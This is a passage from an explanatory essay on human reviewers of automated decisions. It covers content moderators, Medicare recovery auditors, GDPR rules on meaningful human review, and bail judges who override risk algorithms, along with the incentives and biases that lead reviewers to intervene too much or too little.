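| Minority raters' average distance from the centre | 0.52 | 0.41 |
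| Correlation between shared viewpoint and rating (1,202 established users) | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note ended up rated helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| The same for other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |

Some minority raters moved towards the centre and others crossed to the majority side. Among the established users, whether a rater and a note shared a viewpoint became less predictive of the rating. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes, where matching the outcome is hardest, fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

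We would expect this if people had begun to rate with the outcome in mind, but a lot else changed at the same time. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and halved its workforce (Blackwell, 2025, *Content Moderation Futures*). The programme's small American pilot ended in November. The platform also relaxed its definition of a helpful note, which is probably why the share of helpful notes rose for both kinds of topic. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the comparison between topics descriptive and say that it does not identify the cause.

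To separate a change in behaviour from the arrival of new people, the study compared raters who had joined before October with those who joined afterwards. The earlier group moved further towards the majority. But the algorithm estimates each rater's position relative to all the other ratings, so a wave of newcomers can shift an established rater's position even if that rater's habits don't change. Introducing the score for a random half of contributors would have been a firmer test.

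Alimohammadi and colleagues also model the incentive. A contributor's rating is a weighted average of their own opinion and the outcome they expect:

rating given = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome.

If a contributor privately rates a note 0.2 and expects the outcome to be 0.8, a ρ of 0.75 leads to a rating of 0.35, and a ρ of 0.25 to a rating of 0.65. The model assumes that ρ is lower for controversial notes, so it isn't evidence that people conform more on those. It does show that once ρ falls below 1, the platform's estimate of helpfulness is wrong for at least some notes, however many people rate them.

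The outcome everyone has to match may also reflect the views of relatively few people. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small and unusually polarised group of users supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings.

As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the model accounts for their viewpoint and leniency, so a consistent dissenter would keep their influence. On past data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. Nobody has tested whether it would make raters more candid.

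### When offences become rare

Agreement scoring explains why a moderator might intervene too little. Moderators might intervene needlessly to justify their role, but the strongest alternative explanation is that people count more things as offences when real offences become rare.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues demonstrated this with coloured dots in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. After the first 200 dots, the share of blue dots fell steadily from half to 6% for some of the students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw the same mix of colours throughout judged the last 200 dots almost exactly as they had judged the first 200.

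In further experiments with dots, Levari and colleagues tried to make the effect go away. They told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer. They instructed people to be consistent, and offered some of them money for it. They also made the change abrupt instead of gradual. People's category of blue widened every time. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, it narrowed.

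The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. One group saw 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see a threat in faces they had previously judged harmless. Another group acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues tested the warnings and payments only with dots, so a warning might still help an ethics board.

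A better AI system puts its reviewer in much the same position. In this invented example, a moderator checks two batches of 1,000 posts that an AI has approved, one before and one after an upgrade that removes nine-tenths of the AI's errors. Each batch contains 200 borderline posts that the rules allow, and the moderator catches every violation.

| | Before the upgrade | After, same standard | After, wider standard |
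|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Borderline posts removed | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Total removed | 220 | 40 | 80 |
| Override precision | 91% | 50% | 25% |

The upgrade alone lowers precision, as it would for any reviewer with an unchanged standard, and the moderator's wider standard then halves it. The extra removals also hide part of the AI's improvement, as translators' preferential edits do, because violations have fallen by 90% but the moderator's removals by only 64%. A manager could easily conclude that the moderator was inventing work, although the moderator believes that all 80 posts break the rules.

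Quality auditors are even more exposed to this effect. If moderators meet a 98% accuracy target, an auditor sees two errors in every hundred decisions, so errors are rarer than the blue dots were at the end of the Harvard experiment. Some of the error marks that moderators disputed could have come from auditors whose idea of an error had widened.

### Feedback can reverse the effect

Older research found the opposite problem, that people, including human inspectors, tend to miss rare targets. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that either result can occur, depending on whether people receive feedback. In the study, 51 people judged whether dots were blue, with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots.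 People then called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it.

A second experiment used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, with similar results. But people who first did the task with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped, so a period of feedback may have some lasting effect.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and may compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. Although the people in these experiments had no role to justify, the first habit is close to the role-justifying motive, because a reviewer who feels that they ought to be finding something might describe it in the same words.

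Moderators get feedback only on the decisions that auditors sample, so the direction in which their judgments will drift is hard to predict. Auditors learn that they have wrongly marked a decision as an error when the moderator contests it, but moderators have no reason to report an error that the auditor missed. Disputes should therefore make auditors more cautious about marking decisions as wrong, if they accept the corrections. If a site abolished disputes to stop the fighting, its auditors might begin to mark more decisions as wrong.

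*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with people who label images, found that they missed more targets when targets were rare, as earlier research had. Combining several people's answers usually reduced errors. But in one of the studies, when only 10% of images contained a target, adding more people increased the share of targets the group missed. A majority vote makes errors more common when most reviewers lean toward the same wrong answer.

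### Does the category always widen?

Other researchers reproduced the shift with colours in two experiments, reported in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. They also found that changing the mix of colours altered how similar the colours looked to people who were not sorting them into categories. This suggests that part of the effect lies in how people see the items, and a wish to look useful would not explain that part.

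One possible explanation is range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, in which people judge an item partly by its position between the most extreme examples they have seen and partly by its rank among them. If most of the very blue dots disappear, a purplish dot moves up the ranking and looks bluer. In a later study, Levari added more extreme examples of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, and the effect shrank or vanished. Seeing an occasional flagrant violation could therefore help moderators apply a consistent standard, though nobody appears to have tried this on a platform.

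Albrecht and Spektor summarise that study in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) and question whether the effect is universal. They cite experiments by Devine and colleagues in which people's judgements of women's body size shifted but their judgements of men's did not, which suggests that stereotypes and earlier learning matter. A moderator's standard might likewise stay the same for nudity, which the rules define closely, but drift for harassment.

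Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network did the reverse of Levari's participants, missing 39% of the rare items and raising almost no false alarms. They conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. But they trained the network with the correct answers, which makes it more like the participants in Lyu's experiments who received feedback. Those participants also became more reluctant to choose the rare category.

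The evidence for reviewers at work is more limited. The ethics-board experiment comes closest, but its participants were only role-playing. In the study of rhetoric in research papers, annotators are expected to find more phrases annoying as they read, because annoying ones are rare. The proposed test, which would vary how many examples they see first, has not yet been run.

### What would show the motive

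There seems to be no direct evidence that moderators or their auditors overturn decisions to justify their jobs. The disputes at Facebook's contractors show that auditors could not always defend their marks, but a widened standard, unclear rules, haste or disagreement would explain those marks just as well as a wish to justify the job.

Platforms already keep much of the data they would need to study auditors' marks: the AI's decision, the moderator's decision, the auditor's mark and the result of any dispute. A company could send a random sample of the marks to experts who don't know what anyone decided, and check whether the share of needless marks rises as moderators make fewer mistakes. A rise would not reveal the auditors' motive, because it would also occur if their standard for what counts as a mistake had widened.

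An experiment could test whether auditors mark correct decisions as wrong because their standard for an error widens when errors are rare, or because they want to justify their jobs. The company would give auditors batches of decisions with known right answers, in which either 2% or 20% were wrong. It would tell half of the auditors that managers would see how many errors they had found, and the other half that nobody would. If a widening standard is responsible, auditors should mark more correct decisions as wrong in the 2% batches, whatever they were told. If they are trying to justify their jobs, they should do so more when they expect managers to see their totals, especially in the 2% batches, where there are few real errors to report.

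Auditors under observation could also mark more errors because they fear blame for missing some. To test this, the company could promise some auditors that missed errors would carry no penalty. It could also look at which errors they mark. An auditor who wants a respectable total can easily find decisions where the moderator removed the right post but picked a debatable reason from the menu, whereas one who is afraid of missing something serious should concentrate on harmful posts that the moderator left up.

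The same design would work for moderators who handle appeals against an AI's removals. The company would vary the share of removals that were wrong and whether managers saw how often each moderator reversed the AI. It would have to suspend scoring by agreement during the test, because otherwise moderators who wanted to stand out might hold back to protect their scores.

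## Auditors who must find something

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. They test its controls, such as a rule that a second manager must approve every large payment, and report weaknesses, called findings, to the people in charge.

Like other reviewers who leave good work alone, auditors who report no findings have little to show for their effort. An audit department worried about its standing therefore has a reason to produce findings.

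### Small findings that hide large ones

*Finding the Findings Sweet Spot* (Jacka, 2021) is a column in the profession's magazine, *Internal Auditor*, by Mike Jacka, a certified internal auditor who co-founded a consulting and training business. According to Jacka, some audit departments feel they haven't proved their value unless they find something in every audit. Others avoid conflict to get along with everyone. Some do both by reporting something every time but making sure it is of little consequence, and they present minor issues as major ones to seem hard at work.

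Suppose auditors examining a purchasing department notice that a dozen expense claims lack a date, and that a senior director keeps giving contracts to one supplier without asking for other bids. If they report only the missing dates, they can show that they found something without making enemies.

The executives benefit too. They can leave the small repairs to junior staff, announce that they have fixed everything the auditors found, and point to the long report as proof of strong oversight. They praise the auditors, who conclude that they are doing a good job, while the larger problems stay hidden. Jacka ends the story with the organisation's collapse and the head of audit in line at the unemployment office.

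This behaviour comes from a fear of conflict as well as the wish to justify a role. An auditor who only wanted to look valuable would report the director's contracts, because one serious finding is more impressive than a dozen trivial ones. An auditor who also fears conflict prefers findings that nobody minds. That fear is strongest when auditors need the approval of the people they are examining.

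The harm also differs from that of a needless edit or override, because it comes from the serious problem the auditors left out and the false reassurance their report gives. The missing dates are real, and adding them may be a slight improvement, so checking each finding would show that the auditors were right. An organisation could discover the harm only by looking for problems the auditors did not report.

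Jacka knows the profession from the inside, but gives no figures and names no departments. Jacka thinks most departments fall somewhere between the worst and the best, and admits to spending perhaps 90% of two columns on the worst. One reader replied that he had left internal auditing because of the need to find something in every audit. His reply is a second firsthand account, but it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

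A report full of small findings can also have innocent causes. The organisation may have no serious problems, or its executives may have hidden them well. The auditors may also have begun to count smaller problems as weaknesses when real weaknesses became rare, just as participants in experiments by Levari and colleagues began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. The auditors' working notes would help to distinguish these explanations. If the director's contracts appear in the notes but not in the report, the auditors knew about the problem and chose to leave it out.

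Scoring auditors on the number of findings would give them more reason to pad their reports with minor ones, since twelve missing dates could count for more than one corrupt contract. Paying them by the value of their findings removes that distortion but gives them a direct financial reason to find fault.

### How Medicare pays for findings

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays some of its auditors this way. It receives more than a billion claims a year from over a million hospitals, doctors and other providers. It has to pay them before anyone reads the medical records, as federal judge Williams (2014) explains in *CGI Federal Inc. v. The United States*. Private firms called recovery audit contractors then look for payments that Medicare should not have made, and earn a share of the money they correct. That share ranged from 9% to 12.5%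 across firms in the period that Shi (2023) studied in *Monitoring for Waste*.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets the terms. The steps below follow CMS's *Statement of Work for the Part A/B Medicare Fee-for-Service Recovery Audit Contractor*, which covers three of the programme's five regions:

1. The firm proposes a topic to review, with rules for selecting claims and a list of questions for its reviewers. CMS has to approve the topic.
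2. The firm searches for likely errors among claims that Medicare paid in the past three years. It may not choose claims at random or target one only because it is expensive.
3. If the claims data show an error with certainty, software can make the decision. Otherwise the firm requests the medical record, and a nurse, therapist or certified coder (a specialist in billing codes) normally has 30 days to decide.
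4. The provider has 30 days to dispute the result with the firm. A doctor from the hospital can ask to speak to the firm's medical director.
5. Another contractor, which processes Medicare's claims, works out the exact amount and demands it back.
6. The provider can appeal, first to the claims processor and then to an independent contractor. The three further levels are an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal court.
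7. The firm can collect its fee once the provider has lost at the second level or let the deadline pass. If the provider wins at any later level, the firm has to return the fee.

The last step protects Medicare from paying for findings that fail on appeal, but doubtful findings can still be profitable, because a firm that loses an appeal loses only its fee and what it spent defending its decision. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is only a 30% chance that Medicare was wrong to pay $10,000 for a hospital stay, and the firm's fee is 12%, or $1,200. Suppose also that the hospital appeals half of all wrong denials and always wins, and that correct denials always stand. Approving the stay earns the firm nothing, while denying it earns an average of $1,200 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = $780 before appeal costs. Even if the hospital appealed every wrong denial, the average would be $360.

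CMS has other incentives for firms to be accurate. An independent contractor checks a sample of each firm's decisions every month, and CMS expects at least 95% of them to be right. Each percentage point above that raises the firm's fee by 0.2 percentage points. CMS also expects at least 90% of first-level appeals to uphold the firm's decision, and adds 0.1 percentage points to the fee for each percentage point above that. A firm with a perfect record on both measures would raise a 15% fee to 17%. A firm that does badly can lose its approval to review certain topics, or its contract.

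The same document offers a larger bonus for speed. CMS adds 1.5 points to the fee for any claim the firm reviews within six months of payment, because it believes recent cases do most to change how providers behave. On such a claim, the firm earns more for speed than for raising its accuracy from 95% to 100%.

The rules could also reward wrong denials with access to more records. CMS lets firms request more records from providers with high denial rates and fewer from those with low ones, which directs attention to the providers who make the most mistakes. But if CMS counts denials before appeals have corrected them, a firm that wrongly denies a hospital's claims can then request more of that hospital's records.

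Firms have to check their own reviewers each month, using a random sample of reviews that ended in a finding. These checks can expose needless findings but not errors that reviewers overlooked. Focusing on needless findings makes sense when the firm already has a financial reason to find errors, but it would work badly for Jacka's timid auditors.

The terms also require CMS to approve any use of AI, and software that suggests a billing code may only guide the certified coder, who makes the decision. The coder is therefore in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, and works for a firm that earns money only if the original payment was wrong.

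Even when firms are paid for findings, their reviewers often find nothing. Shi describes how each firm runs its own algorithm to flag suspicious hospital stays, and a nurse or coder then reads the record. In 2011, 57% of these manual reviews ended with no finding, 37% with an overpayment and 6% with an underpayment. A firm that denied every stay it could would have had far fewer reviews with no finding. The reviewers may have been conscientious or may not have shared in the fee, and the firms may have wanted to avoid appeals they expected to lose. The figures don't show how many of the overpayment findings were right.

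### The dispute over when to pay

The original contracts, signed in 2008, were more generous to the firms. CMS paid the fee as soon as it collected the money from the provider, typically 41 days after the demand. A firm had to return the fee only if the provider won an appeal while the contract was still running. Because appeals could take two years, a firm might have kept its fee for a finding that a judge later rejected.

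CMS tried to close this gap in 2013 by proposing that firms wait for their fees until the second level of appeal was over. All four firms refused, saying they could not accept the change without a higher fee. In the eventual compromise, CMS raised their fees, and the firms agreed to return them whenever a provider won an appeal, even after the contract ended. Each firm also had to set money aside for these repayments and get a guarantee from its parent company.

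In January 2014, CMS put the delay into its terms for new contracts anyway. According to an internal explanation that Williams quotes, CMS felt that firms should not be paid until it was clear that the provider owed the money. A provider who had lost two appeals would probably lose the third, so CMS could be fairly confident by then. But the third level could take two years or more, and CMS thought it unreasonable to make firms wait that long.

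One of the four firms, CGI, challenged the new terms in court. According to Justia's summary of *CGI Fed. Inc. v. United States* (2015), the terms would have postponed payment until 120 to 420 days after the demand. Williams ruled for the government in August 2014, but an appeals court reversed the decision in March 2015. The appeals court relied on a purchasing regulation that bars contract terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice. Its ruling therefore did not depend on whether later payment would make auditors more careful.

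The delay still took effect. CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017) gives the date as 31 October 2016, and the Statement of Work includes the same rule. Healthcare Dive reported that CGI did not win any of the new contracts.

According to CMS, the delay helps assure providers that the auditor's decision was correct. It probably affects the auditor's incentives less than this suggests, since firms already had to return the fee for a finding that failed. The main change is that the firm now waits longer for its fee when a finding is contested. This encourages firms to make findings that providers will accept. Some of these will be clearly right, but others may be too small to be worth appealing, a version of Jacka's trivial findings. CMS rules out the smallest by paying no fee on overpayments of less than $25.

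### Why the appeal figures differ

The two sides quote very different figures for how often these auditors are wrong, and both can be accurate. Medicare first tried the programme in a few states between 2005 and 2008. Of the overpayments that auditors alleged, providers appealed 14% and successfully challenged about 4.6%, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare Audit Recovery Program Has Recovered $700M in Overpayments to Providers*. Officials can therefore say that more than 95% of findings stood, while hospitals can say that about a third of appeals succeeded.

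According to Williams, in 2011, when the programme was national, providers appealed 6.7% of overpayments. Fewer than half of those appeals succeeded at any level, so providers overturned less than 3.4% of findings. But hospitals surveyed by their trade association, the AHA, reported appealing 45% of denials in the third quarter of 2016.

Part of the gap arises because the 2011 figure covers every kind of provider, including doctors and laboratories, while the survey covers only hospitals that chose to respond. A denied hospital stay is usually worth more than a corrected laboratory bill, so a hospital has more reason to contest it. Hospitals with many disputes may also be more willing to answer a survey about them.

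Medicare did not let the firms question whether hospital stays were necessary until 2011, and hospitals soon fought back with appeals. In the appendix to *Monitoring for Waste* (2023), Shi reports that the number of appeals reaching the third level rose by 500% between 2011 and 2013. By the middle of 2014, 800,000 cases were waiting at that level. Some of the appeals were part of a deliberate campaign to overwhelm the system, so the rise does not prove that the auditors had become less accurate.

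CMS then offered hospitals 68% of the value of their denied claims if they dropped all their appeals. Hospitals gave up almost 350,000 appeals in return for $1.5 billion. A hospital with a weak case would have been glad of the offer, but one with a strong case might also have accepted it to avoid waiting for years. Nobody ruled on these claims, so overturn rates from the programme's busiest period leave out a large group of disputed findings.

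Appeal rates can't measure the share of findings that were wrong, because providers don't appeal every wrong finding. Appealing takes time, and a provider may prefer to pay back a small sum it doesn't owe. CMS's monthly accuracy checks avoid this problem by sampling the firm's decisions whether or not anyone appealed. However, the checkers receive the firm's case file, including its reasons, which may make them more likely to agree. A stricter test would give them only the medical record and the payment rules.

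### What the audits saved and cost

Auditors with a financial reason to find fault may still be worth paying. Shi measured the effects of the programme after 2011, when it expanded to cover unnecessary hospital stays. Medicare pays a fixed sum for most stays, so short ones were especially profitable. For the same conditions, it paid two to three times as much for a short admission as for observing the patient without admitting them. Firms reclaimed $229 million from hospitals in 2010 and $3.15 billion in 2012.

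The firms targeted hospitals where they expected to find errors, so directly comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a boundary between two audit regions. They served similar areas but faced different firms, some of which audited far more than others. For example, one hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44% of its admissions audited in 2011, while its neighbours across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42%. To remove the effect of targeting, Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state.

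Auditing an extra 1% of a hospital's admissions in 2011 reduced its Medicare admissions by about 2% over the next two years. Stays of two days or less fell by 4.6%, with little change in longer ones. Most of the savings came from stays that hospitals no longer billed for, and a much smaller part came from money the auditors took back.

The table shows Shi's estimates of what that extra auditing saved and cost per hospital by the end of 2015. The first column assumes that hospitals accepted the settlement and got back 68% of the reclaimed money. The last row is calculated from the others.

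| | With the settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for stays that no longer took place | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
| Reclaimed payments that Medicare kept | $0.23 million | $0.72 million |
| Total saving to Medicare | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Fees to auditors | $0.09 million | $0.09 million |
| Hospitals' costs of compliance | $0.46 million | $0.46 million |
| Saving per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
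| Saving per dollar of fees and hospital costs | $3.80 | $4.70 |

Shi's main result is that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on auditors. But hospitals spent about five times as much on compliance as Medicare spent on the auditors' fees. With the hospitals' costs included, the return is still good but much smaller. Medicare's saving also overstates the gain to society, because part of it is income that hospitals lost.

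Most of the hospitals' extra spending came in 2011 alone, which suggests a one-time investment rather than ongoing paperwork. Some of it went to software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules and advises whether an admission is necessary. Hospitals that already had this software in 2010 had a smaller share of their claims denied. This is some evidence that the auditors followed the rules, because software that applies those rules could not have protected hospitals against arbitrary denials.

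### Whether patients suffered

The savings would not be worthwhile if hospitals had turned away people who needed care. Shi tested whether they had, using a 2013 rule that stopped auditors from questioning whether a stay was necessary if it lasted past two midnights. The stay was measured from the patient's arrival at the emergency department. A patient who arrived at 11 p.m. would pass the second midnight after 25 hours, while one who arrived at 1 a.m. would need 47. Hospitals therefore ran a greater risk of an audit if they admitted the later patient, even if the two were equally ill.

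Shi compared patients who came to Florida emergency departments in the three hours before midnight with those who came in the three hours after. Once the rule took effect, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who came after midnight and 0.7 points more likely to keep them under observation. Admissions fell most for patients in the middle of the severity range, whose chance of being admitted dropped by as much as 5 points, or a quarter.

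These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in the group with the largest drop in admissions, so most of the deterred admissions probably had little medical value. But return visits are a rough measure, and the Florida records did not include deaths. Shi found no increase in deaths among emergency patients in Medicare's own data, but considers that result only suggestive because those data identify emergency visits unreliably.

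The study measures the effect of the whole programme, so it can't show how many individual findings were needless. A hospital may cut unnecessary admissions because it fears audits, even if some of the auditors' denials are wrong. The study also can't show whether salaried auditors would have done better, because all the firms earned a share of what they corrected. The firms' audit rates still differed greatly, which Shi thinks may reflect differences in their backgrounds, algorithms or negotiated fees.

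Medicare suspended most of these audits in 2014 after hospitals complained, yet admissions did not return to their earlier level. Hospitals had already installed the software, and they knew auditors might later question stays from up to three years before. Shi suggests that Medicare could therefore audit intensively at first and less afterwards. The programme is now much smaller than at its peak. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) reports $382 million in recovered overpayments, most of it from outpatient care rather than the hospital stays Shi studied.

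## Judges and officials who must show independent judgement

Medicare's recovery auditors earn a fee when they disagree with a payment. Officials who review automated decisions may instead have a legal reason to disagree, because courts and regulators can treat decisions as unreviewed when the reviewer only approves them.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

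A company can therefore avoid Article 22 by involving a person, but only if that person has a real part in the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) cites guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities that require the involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under these guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result.

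In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider package. Member states removed the changes from a draft compromise, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a digital rights group that thought they would weaken the article. The package was still under negotiation in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

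Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article does not warn against needless overrides.

These duties do not fully apply yet. Without new legislation, they would have covered high-risk systems outside product regulation from 2 August 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*. Digital Policy Alert reports that amendments postponing them came into force on 27 July.

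The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of the GDPR. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that, since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

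Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on this phrase in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should understand how the system works, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. They should review every affected person's case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

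The ICO sets no minimum rate of disagreement. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful even though the warning follows from the flag. But the draft says that review should "ensure actual impact on the outcome", which a cautious organisation could take to mean that reviewers must change some results.

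The details may still change. The law firm Edwin Coe expects final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code. In *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, Kennedys advises organisations to watch for further legislation that defines "meaningful". In a May impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations have applied the requirement inconsistently.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

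On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how Uber made these decisions. Software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, then two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's findings.

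The court held that Uber had closed three of the accounts by solely automated means. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had given these drivers a chance to respond. According to Turner (2023), a barrister, the court reversed the lower court on this point, finding the reviews not much more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases where the risk team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account.

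The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court accepted that a person had really been involved, even though that person reached the same conclusion as the software. A reviewer could therefore agree with the software, as long as Uber could show that someone had considered the individual case.

Metikoš explains that drivers in the Uber and Ola cases also asked how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud. The court largely granted these requests. Its finding about symbolic review concerned the closed Uber accounts.

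The EU's Court of Justice came closer to treating agreement with a system's output as a sign of automation. In December 2023 it ruled on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan if the applicant's score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing such a score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, so SCHUFA could not avoid Article 22 simply because someone at a bank made the final decision.

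### When agreement looks like neglect

These rules could encourage needless overrides. An organisation that has to prove its reviewers influence decisions can easily point to a log of overrides, but it is much harder to prove that a reviewer thought carefully before agreeing.

Suppose a benefits office uses a system that gets 990 of 1,000 cases right. A perfect reviewer would override 10 decisions. If the office worries that a 1% override rate looks like rubber-stamping and tells reviewers to aim for 5%, they must override 50 to meet the target. At least 40 of those decisions were right, so at most 20% of the overrides can correct an error.

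No study appears to show that officials override more often for this reason. That the legal rules lead to needless overrides is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. The company itself is liable for breaking Article 22, and its reviewers may never hear about the legal risk unless managers pass on the pressure. Companies can also show that a review was real by recording reasons or interviewing people, as Uber did with the fourth driver. The incentive should now be weaker in Britain, where a company that fails the test usually has to provide safeguards rather than stop making the decisions.

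An agency could test whether counting agreement causes needless overrides by telling some reviewers that inspectors will count how often they agree with the system, and telling others that inspectors will read their reasons. If it does, the first group should reverse the system's correct decisions more often than the second.

### Measuring bail judges against an algorithm

American courts have also required human discretion when algorithms are used. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes rulings by the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin that allow risk scores in sentencing if judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them.

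Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or a new arrest before the case ended. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that gave two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation, and facts the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges.

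The algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, and judges overrode 12% of those recommendations. They overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain. For every 100 defendants, judges were harsher than the algorithm in about 10 cases and more lenient in about 9, so a simple preference for detention can't explain the overrides.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 84% of defendants, for example, they compared those decisions with releasing the 84% who had the lowest risk scores. They used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

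Each judge saw a similar mix of these low-scoring defendants, but some judges released nearly all of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% and estimated that 13.8% of the group would have misbehaved if the court had released everyone in it. A judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm but a misconduct rate of 17% would therefore be about 3 points worse. The researchers repeated the calculation with different score limits to compare every judge with the algorithm.

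About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points among the people they released. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain (95% interval roughly 42% to 97%).

If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of the people they actually released. This shows how poorly the judges chose whom to release. Total misconduct would still have been higher with everyone released, at about 15 of every 100 defendants compared with about 13 under the judges.

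Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second, so luck does not explain the differences between them. Different views about which misconduct matters most do not explain the differences either, since 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

### What the better judges did differently

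The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and the two groups were similar in gender, race, politics and experience on the bench. Police work was the only background factor that clearly mattered, and former police officers were less likely to beat the algorithm.

The better and weaker judges used the information in the risk score in much the same way, so Angelova and colleagues think the difference lies in how the judges used private information. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with warning signs that did predict it, such as an official's note that the defendant might threaten others.

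The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The extra detentions did not measurably reduce misconduct, and release rates had returned to normal by the fourth shift.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic facts such as race. This evidence is suggestive because the group was small, and *Man and machine* cautions that even the full sample contained only 62 judges.

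The better judges' results may also reflect the conditions they set for release. They were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision before trial. If these conditions prevented misconduct, some of the judges' advantage came from changing what defendants did after release, rather than from predicting it. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention would miss that contribution.

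The study gives little support to the idea that judges override algorithms to look independent. Judges' attention to a missing telephone number suggests that they mistakenly believe they have useful information the algorithm lacks. Their reaction to violent arrests could come from vivid memories, which is the explanation the researchers favour, or from fear of blame. But the study did not vary who could see a judge's overrides, so it can't rule out a wish to show independence.

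Officials outside the courts have made similar mistakes. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, evaluated two algorithms in a government inspections department. Both made better predictions than the inspectors, but this did not lead to better decisions because inspectors overrode the recommendations, and their overrides did not advance the department's other goals either.

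### Judges before an election

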